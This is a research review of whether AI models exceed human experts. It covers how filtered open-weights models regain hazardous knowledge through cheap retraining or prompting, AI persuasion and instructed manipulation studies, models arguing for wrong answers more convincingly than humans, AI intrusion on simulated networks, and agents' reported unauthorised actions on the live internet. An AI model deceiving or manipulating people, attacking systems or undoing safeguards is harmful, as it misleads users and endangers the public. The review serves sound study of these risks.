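Some developers already filter their training data, so a document's presence on the internet doesn't mean that a model has learned from it. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the training data for its open-weights model, which anyone can download and modify. By contrast, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering for personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. Beam's developers left detection tailored to individual harms for future training.

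Deciding what to remove is also difficult. Chen and colleagues' most accurate classifier on a test set of artificial documents used a large language model. But when they used it to recheck documents that the small classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

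### Supplying the documents again

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that a user puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Filtered models performed well when given the abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to read a technical passage and answer questions about it, which the models had learned from other text.

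This was an easy test of that ability. The researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the model had to find a fact but didn't have to apply it to a new problem. They also point out that a person could find any document that a model finds with a search tool, which limits how much the model adds. A model adds more when it combines many documents or explains them to somebody who couldn't follow them alone, and the experiment didn't test either.

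Someone with a copy of an open-weights model can also restore the missing knowledge by further training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens, equivalent to two passes through a collection of 24,453 specialist papers. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. Even so, Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost of one such attack on the *Deep Ignorance* model at only about $50, and they restored their own largest protein model's performance for $80 or less.

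Researchers are working on ways to make this harder. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confines knowledge of a subject to certain parameters during training so that developers can delete those parameters afterwards. *DETER* (2026) explores using the excluded text to make a model harder to retrain on the subject. None of the defences tested in *Deep Ignorance* held when an attacker both retrained the model and put the relevant passage in the prompt. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution.

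An attacker may spend more on the documents than on computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that making the WMDP datasets and tests, which are fairly harmless, cost over $200,000, and they expect truly hazardous material to be harder to assemble. Retraining and prompting also work only with material that somebody has written down, so neither can give a model the part of a weapons scientist's skill that was never recorded.

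## Do models persuade as well as the best human persuaders?

In written conversations with strangers, leading language models have changed people's minds more than champion debaters and professional fundraisers did. The main evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

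In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged between two and ten rounds of messages with a persuader, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. A persuader's effect is the difference in points between the final ratings of the persuaded group and the control group, adjusted for each person's initial rating. The AI persuaders were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

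### From ordinary people to champion debaters

The human persuaders ranged from typical to rare skill.

| Human persuaders | How the researchers chose them | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Recruited from an online survey panel | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Won through a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Worked for a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |
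| 56 elite debaters | Had competed at world championships | 4.6 |

The researchers tried to help the experts do well. Experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and win bonuses of £1,000. The elite debaters each held about five practice conversations over about an hour and a half. The selected laypeople practised in the tournament, where their only feedback was whether they had advanced. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, received the issues a week ahead and competed for the same prizes as the selected laypeople.

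The AI's 4.6-point lead over the elite debaters is based on its average across several experiments. In the experiment the debaters took part in, the AI led by 6.0 points.

Elite debaters were only 3.6 points more persuasive than random laypeople, a smaller gap than the one between the debaters and the AI. On this task, a model that reproduced an ordinary persuader would already have more than half of an elite debater's effect, so the rarity of champion debaters in the training data offers little protection.

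Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each person was. None of the 318 individual estimates, which include some debaters twice (before and after coaching), exceeded the AI's average effect of 13.9 points. But the elite debaters averaged only about 18 conversations each, so a few stubborn partners could change a debater's average a lot, and it would be hard to tell an exceptionally gifted debater from a lucky one. The statistical model detected no differences in skill among these debaters, so the researchers assumed their skill varied by the small amount estimated across all the groups.

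Other kinds of expert might also do better. The study included no experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians. Every persuader was also a stranger to the person they were persuading, so none could draw on the kind of trust that a friend or doctor can.

### Slowing the AI down

In the second experiment, 43 elite debaters received a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

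The researchers also tested an AI that had to write at a debater's pace. A program delayed each message by about as long as a debater took to reply. Length was harder to control, because models only loosely followed instructions about how many words to write. The researchers therefore reset the target every day:

$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t \bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average message length, $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average so far, and $p_t$ is the share of the conversations already collected. For example, if the debaters averaged 51 words and a model had averaged 60 words halfway through, the new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 60)/0.5, or 42 words, which would bring the final average back to 51.

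| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

The estimated difference between the restricted AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error from −1.7 to +1.6, so any real difference is probably much smaller than the unrestricted AI's lead.

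Message for message, the models wrote about as persuasively as elite debaters who had trained for this exact task. The models' advantage came from sending more than five times as many words with almost no delay, which no human can do. The earlier proof that a plain imitator can't beat its best author covers only the quality of single answers, not how many good answers a model can give in ten minutes. So a model whose messages are each only as good as the best humans' could still be more persuasive than any of them.

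The tie doesn't establish that the models learned their skill by imitation, since all of them had been through extensive post-training. The researchers also restricted length and speed at the same time, so the test can't separate their effects. The restricted AI had to follow a strategy of giving many facts, which may work poorly within 55 words, and it might have done better with a strategy suited to short messages.

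Some of the AI's advantage in volume also came from the experiment's rules. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, and persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared paragraphs could send long messages much faster than these debaters did.

### More claims per conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues think volume matters because it lets the AI make more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between humans and the unrestricted AI was 0.9 points, which could be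 due to chance.

In a logarithmic relationship, each extra claim adds less than the one before. Cutting the claims from 37 to 12 was associated with a loss of 4.2 points, so each doubling of the number of claims corresponds to roughly 2.6 points. At that rate, the thirteenth claim adds about 0.3 points and the thirty-seventh about 0.1.

Participants' ratings fit this account. Restricting the AI lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they learned from it by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points, and they found the restricted AI more human-like.

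An important weakness of the analysis is that the number of claims wasn't assigned at random. The restriction also changed the length and speed of the messages, and long, rapid messages may give people less opportunity to think of objections. Even if the claims cause the effect, we can't tell from the data why. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

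The human persuaders don't seem to have done better by relying on rapport instead of facts. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or sympathetic listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

### Choosing a technique instead of a person

The models gave so many facts because they were prompted to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, had found that prompting models to do this worked best. In that study, 19 models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. A program randomly picked one of eight prompts for each conversation. One was simply an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and the others prescribed techniques from research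 on persuasion, such as telling stories or appealing to the other person's moral values.

The prompt that asked for facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. The next-best technique beat the basic prompt by 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, a style of conversation built on listening and shared experience, did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

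The successful prompt specifies a technique but not who is writing. Prompts that specify a kind of person have increased persuasion less. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive overall when it wrote as a supporter of the reader's political party. It is also easier to choose a good technique, because researchers can assign techniques at random and measure the results. The best technique for a model may not be the one skilled humans favour, and here it was the one that made most use of the model's speed.

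The technique reduced accuracy. When one version of GPT-4o used the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Although the prompt asked for high-quality facts, the models seem to have made more claims than they could support.

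Participants were poor at noticing false claims. In the later study with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Someone trying to spread a false belief would therefore lose little persuasive power from the drop in accuracy.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also tried success conditioning. They had a record from their experiments of which conversations worked, so they trained two open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive ones. This raised the models' persuasive effect by only 0.26 points, and the increase could be due to chance.

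In a second method, the researchers used the same kind of record, from 56,283 conversations, to train a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3. The method raised a small model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger version of GPT-4o.

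Imitation may have gained so little because many of those conversations succeeded with participants who happened to be easy to persuade. The predictor avoids much of this problem because it compares several replies to the same person at the same point in the conversation.

The predictor helped commercial models less, adding 0.6 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models' replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter much, which fits the loss of diversity that other studies have measured after post-training.

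Personal information about the participant, which many people fear would make AI propaganda especially powerful, added only 0.4 points. Combining the best model, prompt and training would have an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of the model's claims would be inaccurate.

### Donations and lasting effects

People who change their survey answers may not change their behaviour, so the fourth experiment in Hackenburg and colleagues' study measured donations. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After talking with a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers prompted Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, a technique that an earlier study had found effective at getting people to act.

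Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more, which is over three times the effect. The exact ratio is uncertain because the margin of error for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but Claude's effect was clearly larger. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and those who gave also gave about 13 pence more.

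These were small sums that people had just received as a bonus. The canvassers were also working in an unfamiliar medium, since they normally speak to people. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of whether an AI could persuade someone to give away their savings, or whether it would be more persuasive than a canvasser talking to people in person.

The effects also faded. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated. Among 2,782 people from the political experiments who answered again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points, so a single conversation probably matters much less than how often people talk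 to such a system.

### Debates and written messages

Models have had a smaller advantage, or none, in other kinds of contest. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing the debaters' identities. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, but equally on most questions of substance, such as evidence and originality.

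The humans averaged only five debates each, so the exact ranking is unreliable. But the model was evidently about as good as a typical experienced debater, and it did not show the clear lead that newer models had over elite debaters in conversation. The model's age may explain part of the difference, and the format may explain more. In a debate, an opponent can rebut weak claims in front of the audience, while an ordinary participant in a chat has to spot them alone.

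One-way messages also remove typing speed from the comparison. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues showed 4,955 Americans messages by GPT-4 or by professional political consultants. GPT-4's messages, written without role-play, were more persuasive than the consultants' by 3.0 points when arguing for a position and 2.4 points when arguing against one. The advantage appeared only on messages associated with the political right, such as the claim that American elections are rigged. On left-leaning messages, the model and the consultants were about equal. These results support the finding that a model can write at expert level even when it can't gain an advantage by producing more text, but they cover only three issues and a small sample of consultants' work.

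### Manipulation and deception

Most of these experiments measured *persuasion*, meaning any attempt to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from *manipulation*, which deliberately bypasses their ability to reason. *Deception* is manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. A model that wins people over with 37 accurate facts is persuasive but not manipulative, even if whoever deployed it has bad aims.

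Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model gave one-sided advice about public policy, investments or food supplements. In one version, its instructions gave it a hidden goal and told it to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, the instructions gave it the hidden goal but told it not to deceive. A control group read cards that also favoured one side.

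In the policy conversations, another language model found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the model's replies when its instructions called for them and in 8.8% when they didn't. But the two versions were about equally effective at changing people's views on policy, and both were more effective than the cards. In other conversations, instructions to manipulate did help the model strengthen more people's existing investment preferences and reverse more people's preferences between supplements. How often a model manipulates is therefore a poor guide to how well it does so. The comparison with cards also doesn't show how the model ranks against a skilled human manipulator.

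Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared deception by a model with deception by people in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants answered ten quiz questions with two options each, while a persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The human persuaders were ordinary people who earned more when they succeeded, and the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

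| Persuader argues for | Participants who agree with a human | Participants who agree with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| The wrong answer | 35.4% | 45.7% |

Claude's advantage over human persuaders was about three times as large when it argued for the wrong answer as when it argued for the right one. Participants who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, participants got 62.4% right with a human persuader and 55.1% with Claude. So Claude deceived better than a typical motivated person, but the experiment included no skilled deceivers.

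Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's willingness to express complete certainty, with words such as "totally", helped it persuade people. That doesn't explain the later results against experts, where the AI used fewer such words than the humans did.

Making up facts seems to add little to the persuasiveness of a model that already argues well. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one large model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying helps.

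False conclusions don't seem much harder to argue for than true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that an AI that misled people was not inherently less persuasive than one that informed them. But instructing the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories, and later corrections reversed the misleading AI's effect. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, which doesn't show how persuasive it could have been.

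A model's persuasiveness may also depend on whether people know they are talking to a machine. According to *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved were more critical of its arguments. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite other research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

None of these experiments compares a model with an experienced fraudster, who may need to keep a victim's trust for months. The quiz suggests that models could be weak at this. Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, mainly because participants grew more resistant when it argued for wrong answers. After participants confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments, their rate of agreement with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%.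 Among participants who did the same with a human persuader, the rate hardly changed.

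## Do models match skilled intruders, and did they learn that by imitation?

Computer intrusion is easier to score than persuasion, because the intruder either gains control of the target or doesn't. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures their intrusion skills in *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for them to attack. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

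Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported higher scores for a later version of the same model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) adds results for Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model that anyone can download.

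| Model | Date of report | Average steps completed | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | not given | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | August 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

With only ten attempts each, two equally able models could easily score 3 and 6. But the newer Mythos checkpoint also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done that before, so the improvement was probably real.

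By August, the strongest closed models finished The Last Ones six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3 did much worse, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. AISI estimated that another leading open-weight result trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The Last Ones is an easier target than most real companies. The model starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and setting off alarms doesn't lower the model's score, so the test doesn't measure stealth. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

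### A harder range

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range based on a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the network has stronger security controls and that its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

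Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded at the simulation in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

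Zero Energy still lacked important defences. Automated software protected its computers, but no security team watched the network or responded to the attack. AISI had also switched off one set of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. AISI also disabled the models' safeguards and did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

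Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI regards the results as a minimum, since a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve them.

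AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AI agents also took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 2026. These incidents are evidence that the agents have skill outside simulations, but not of how they acquired it.

### How quickly the skill has grown

AISI tracks progress with a *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% chance of completing a task that takes an expert 16 minutes.

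In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. In a year, the horizon would grow to 2.8 times its length at the slower rate and 5.9 times at the faster rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI couldn't tell whether this was the start of a faster trend.

These estimates depend on a fairly small set of human completion times. Experts completed just over a third of the tasks under timed conditions, and AISI relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and few people had attempted them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks were too short to measure its limit. AISI also limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which makes results comparable over time but understates what the models can do.

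### Comparisons with human experts

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison between models and experts in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in a university's real computer network, which had about 8,000 machines, and gave several AI systems the same task. Unlike estimates of how long an expert would take, this test shows how models perform against experts. The university had agreed to the test, and its IT staff fixed the weaknesses participants reported.

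The researchers scored each confirmed weakness on how serious it was and how technically difficult it was to find and exploit. The table compares some of the professionals with the leading AI system, ARTEMIS, which coordinates many copies of ordinary language models.

| Participant | Confirmed weaknesses | Seriousness | Difficulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
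| ARTEMIS, using several companies' models | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |

ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. The best professional still had a clear lead in difficulty, and had also studied the network extensively before the official start. That person scored more than four times as much as the weakest professional, so whether a model "matches professionals" depends heavily on which professionals it is compared with.

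GPT-5's score depended heavily on the software used to run it. It scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS, 38.6 with OpenAI's Codex coding tool, and 19.4 with the simpler CyAgent, which was below every human's score. ARTEMIS didn't make GPT-5 noticeably better at short, self-contained hacking puzzles, so Lin and colleagues conclude that it helped the model plan and carry out a long job but didn't add to its knowledge of security. A low score may therefore reflect a poor setup as much as a lack of skill, just as a chess network's default play can understate its ability.

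Hacking competitions allow a comparison with many more people. In capture-the-flag contests, competitors exploit weaknesses in a system to find hidden text. In April 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in two of the hardest, PlaidCTF and the qualifying round for DEF CON, and Claude solved nothing in either. A year later, Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks.

The company Hack The Box ran a contest with 36 challenges in November 2025. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes results for 958 human teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision. Overall, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate, but among the top 5% the ratio fell to 1.69. The best AI teams worked three to four times faster than the best humans. But Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved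 the best AI team* reports that one human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

The two comparisons show that by late 2025 AI systems could outperform most professionals, but not the very best, on some tasks. They predate the models that completed AISI's ranges, so they probably understate what newer models can do. Later comparisons may be harder to arrange because skilled hackers increasingly use AI. In Hack The Box's 2026 competition, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents.

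### Learning from people and learning from practice

A model could have acquired this skill by imitating security researchers, who publish a great deal of their work, or by practising. AISI's scores would look the same either way. The difference lies in how each kind of training changes the model:

$$\text{imitation:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{people}}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y)\big]$$

$$\text{reinforcement learning:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(R(y) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big]$$

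Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model produces the attempt $y$, and $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ is the adjustment to the network that would make $y$ more likely. In imitation, people supply the attempts, and every adjustment makes the model more likely to do what they did. In reinforcement learning, the model makes the attempts itself, and each receives a reward $R(y)$. Training makes attempts more likely if they score above the average reward $b$ and less likely if they score below it.

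This works best when a program can check the result, for example by running code or comparing an answer with the correct one. A program can check intrusion too, since the method AISI uses to score a range could also provide a reward for training. A model trained this way wouldn't need records of what human intruders did. It could in principle learn even the skills of intruders who were never caught, if training penalised it for being noticed on the practice network.

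Success conditioning on a model's own attempts falls between the two, because the model imitates its own successes instead of people's work. The second formula describes this case when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure and $b$ is 0, because failures then contribute nothing. A single round can only select from what the model already does, but after many rounds the model may behave in ways that were extremely rare at the start.

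Long tasks show how much practice can achieve without teaching any new individual skill. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of completing each of 32 steps, and one failure ends the attempt. It will finish only 3.4% of the time. If practice raises its reliability to 98% per step, it will finish 52% of the time. The model could already do every step before training, but it has gone from almost always failing to succeeding about half the time. (Real attempts are more forgiving, because a model can often try a failed step again.)

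### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Much of the argument concerns *pass-at-k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass-at-}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

In a hypothetical set of ten problems, a base model has a 10% chance of solving each one on any attempt. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on seven of them and no chance on the other three. The table shows the average share of problems each version would solve.

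| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 63% |
| 10 | 65% | 70% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 70% |

In this example, training makes the model far more reliable on the first attempt, but the base model can solve more of the problems if it has enough attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, which compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models usually caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts. The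 base models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that they could already produce them. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger model's written solutions did let it solve new problems.

A base model might reach some right answers by luck, especially when it has hundreds of chances to guess a number. Yue and colleagues checked a sample of the hardest problems by hand and found that the base model had usually produced at least one valid line of reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its answer was correct and another language model judged its reasoning to be correct too. By that measure, the model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of the base model however many attempts they allowed.

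Another reply is that earlier training was too short. For *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the original failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the original model was weakest. In mathematics, where the original was already strong, the trained model sometimes did little or no better when both had many attempts. The original model had learned from the output of a larger model trained by reinforcement learning, so this experiment doesn't compare practice with pure imitation of people.

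*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a plausible account of how models could gain new abilities. The researchers taught a model a set of simple text operations, then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that combined two of them. The model then solved problems that combined more than two. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. Solving these longer combinations is better evidence of new skill than a higher score on familiar problems, although the operations were artificial and far simpler than anything in a real computer network.

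More recent results don't settle the matter. The Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues tested all did about equally well on school mathematics when given 16 attempts at each problem, which fits Yue and colleagues' view. But the base model solved nearly every problem within those attempts, so the test left little room for any new ability to appear.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Success conditioning can't make a model do something it gave zero probability, but a language model gives almost any sequence of words some tiny probability. If a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a researcher who samples 1,000 attempts has only a 0.1% chance of seeing a solution and will probably conclude that the model can't solve it. Whether training then creates the ability or makes it a million times more common is largely a question of wording.

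The distinction also matters less to a victim than to a researcher. Someone attacking a real network can't always make hundreds of attempts, because early failures may alert the defenders. A skill that works once in a thousand tries may therefore be nearly useless to an intruder, but it becomes dangerous if training raises its success rate to 50%, even without adding any new skill.

### Evidence about the origin of intrusion skill

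Testing a model before and after reinforcement learning would be the simplest way to find out where the skill came from. If the base model could already complete a range, imitation would be the main source. But AISI's published scores are for models that had already been through post-training. And if a base model failed, that might mean only that it could not keep to the task, because base models have had little training in using tools or working towards a goal for hours.

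Testing the base model many times would partly solve this problem. If it succeeded occasionally, the skill would be present but unreliable. Existing range results involve far too few attempts for this. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which examines how scores on The Last Ones change with computing budget, uses five attempts per model. Even ten failures in a row, such as those of Claude Opus 4.6, are consistent with a success rate as high as 26%. A large AI company could easily afford a thousand attempts, which would cost $168,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy.

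There is more evidence that models find solutions absent from human records. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited previously unknown weaknesses in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices, which it could not have copied from a published report. Zero Energy also had no planted route for a model to recognise. AISI said that the two successful models "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

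These discoveries rule out simple recall, but not imitation. Human security researchers regularly find unknown weaknesses, mostly with methods they have published. A model that imitated those researchers well enough would apply the same methods to new software and find new weaknesses too. AISI said that it had not seen this behaviour in earlier models, but human experts may still work this way. Stronger evidence against imitation would be a method that experienced researchers could not trace to any earlier human work, like the unfamiliar strategies that game-playing programs have developed through practice alone.

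The pace of improvement is some evidence that imitation isn't the whole explanation. The public record of computer intrusion can't have changed much between April and December 2026, yet in that time the best models went from sometimes completing a weakly defended range to always completing a much harder one. However, larger models can learn more from the same text, so better imitation may account for some of the gain. The improvement between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview would be more informative if Anthropic had explained what training took place between them.

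*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that AISI has suggested intrusion skill may be a byproduct of general progress in coding, reasoning and working independently. Two companies' models reached a similar level within weeks of each other. GPT-5.5 completed 71.4% of expert-level tasks, and Mythos Preview completed 68.6% in the same comparison. AISI also notes that results from the research organisation METR imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks, close to AISI's 4.7 months for cyber tasks. Both facts fit AISI's suggestion, but they would also fit if both companies had trained their models directly on intrusion.

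Little published research covers such direct training. In February 2026, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* described post-training in cybersecurity environments as "underexplored", whereas models that learn security knowledge from specialist text were already mature and widely available. The companies that make the strongest models may have done much more training in these environments without publishing it.

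The most plausible explanation is that models learned most of what they know about computer systems from human text and became reliable at long tasks through reinforcement learning, much of it on ordinary programming. If so, removing documents about hacking from the training data would protect less against intrusion than removing specialist papers protects against biological misuse. A model could still learn to program from harmless text, practise on harmless software, and apply much of that skill to breaking into a network.

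## Do models hold specialist knowledge relevant to biological weapons?

Leading models outperform virologists on written questions about virology experiments, even when the virologists answer only questions in their own speciality. But in the largest trial in a physical laboratory, models made no detectable difference to how many beginners completed the work.

Most of the written tests come from SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

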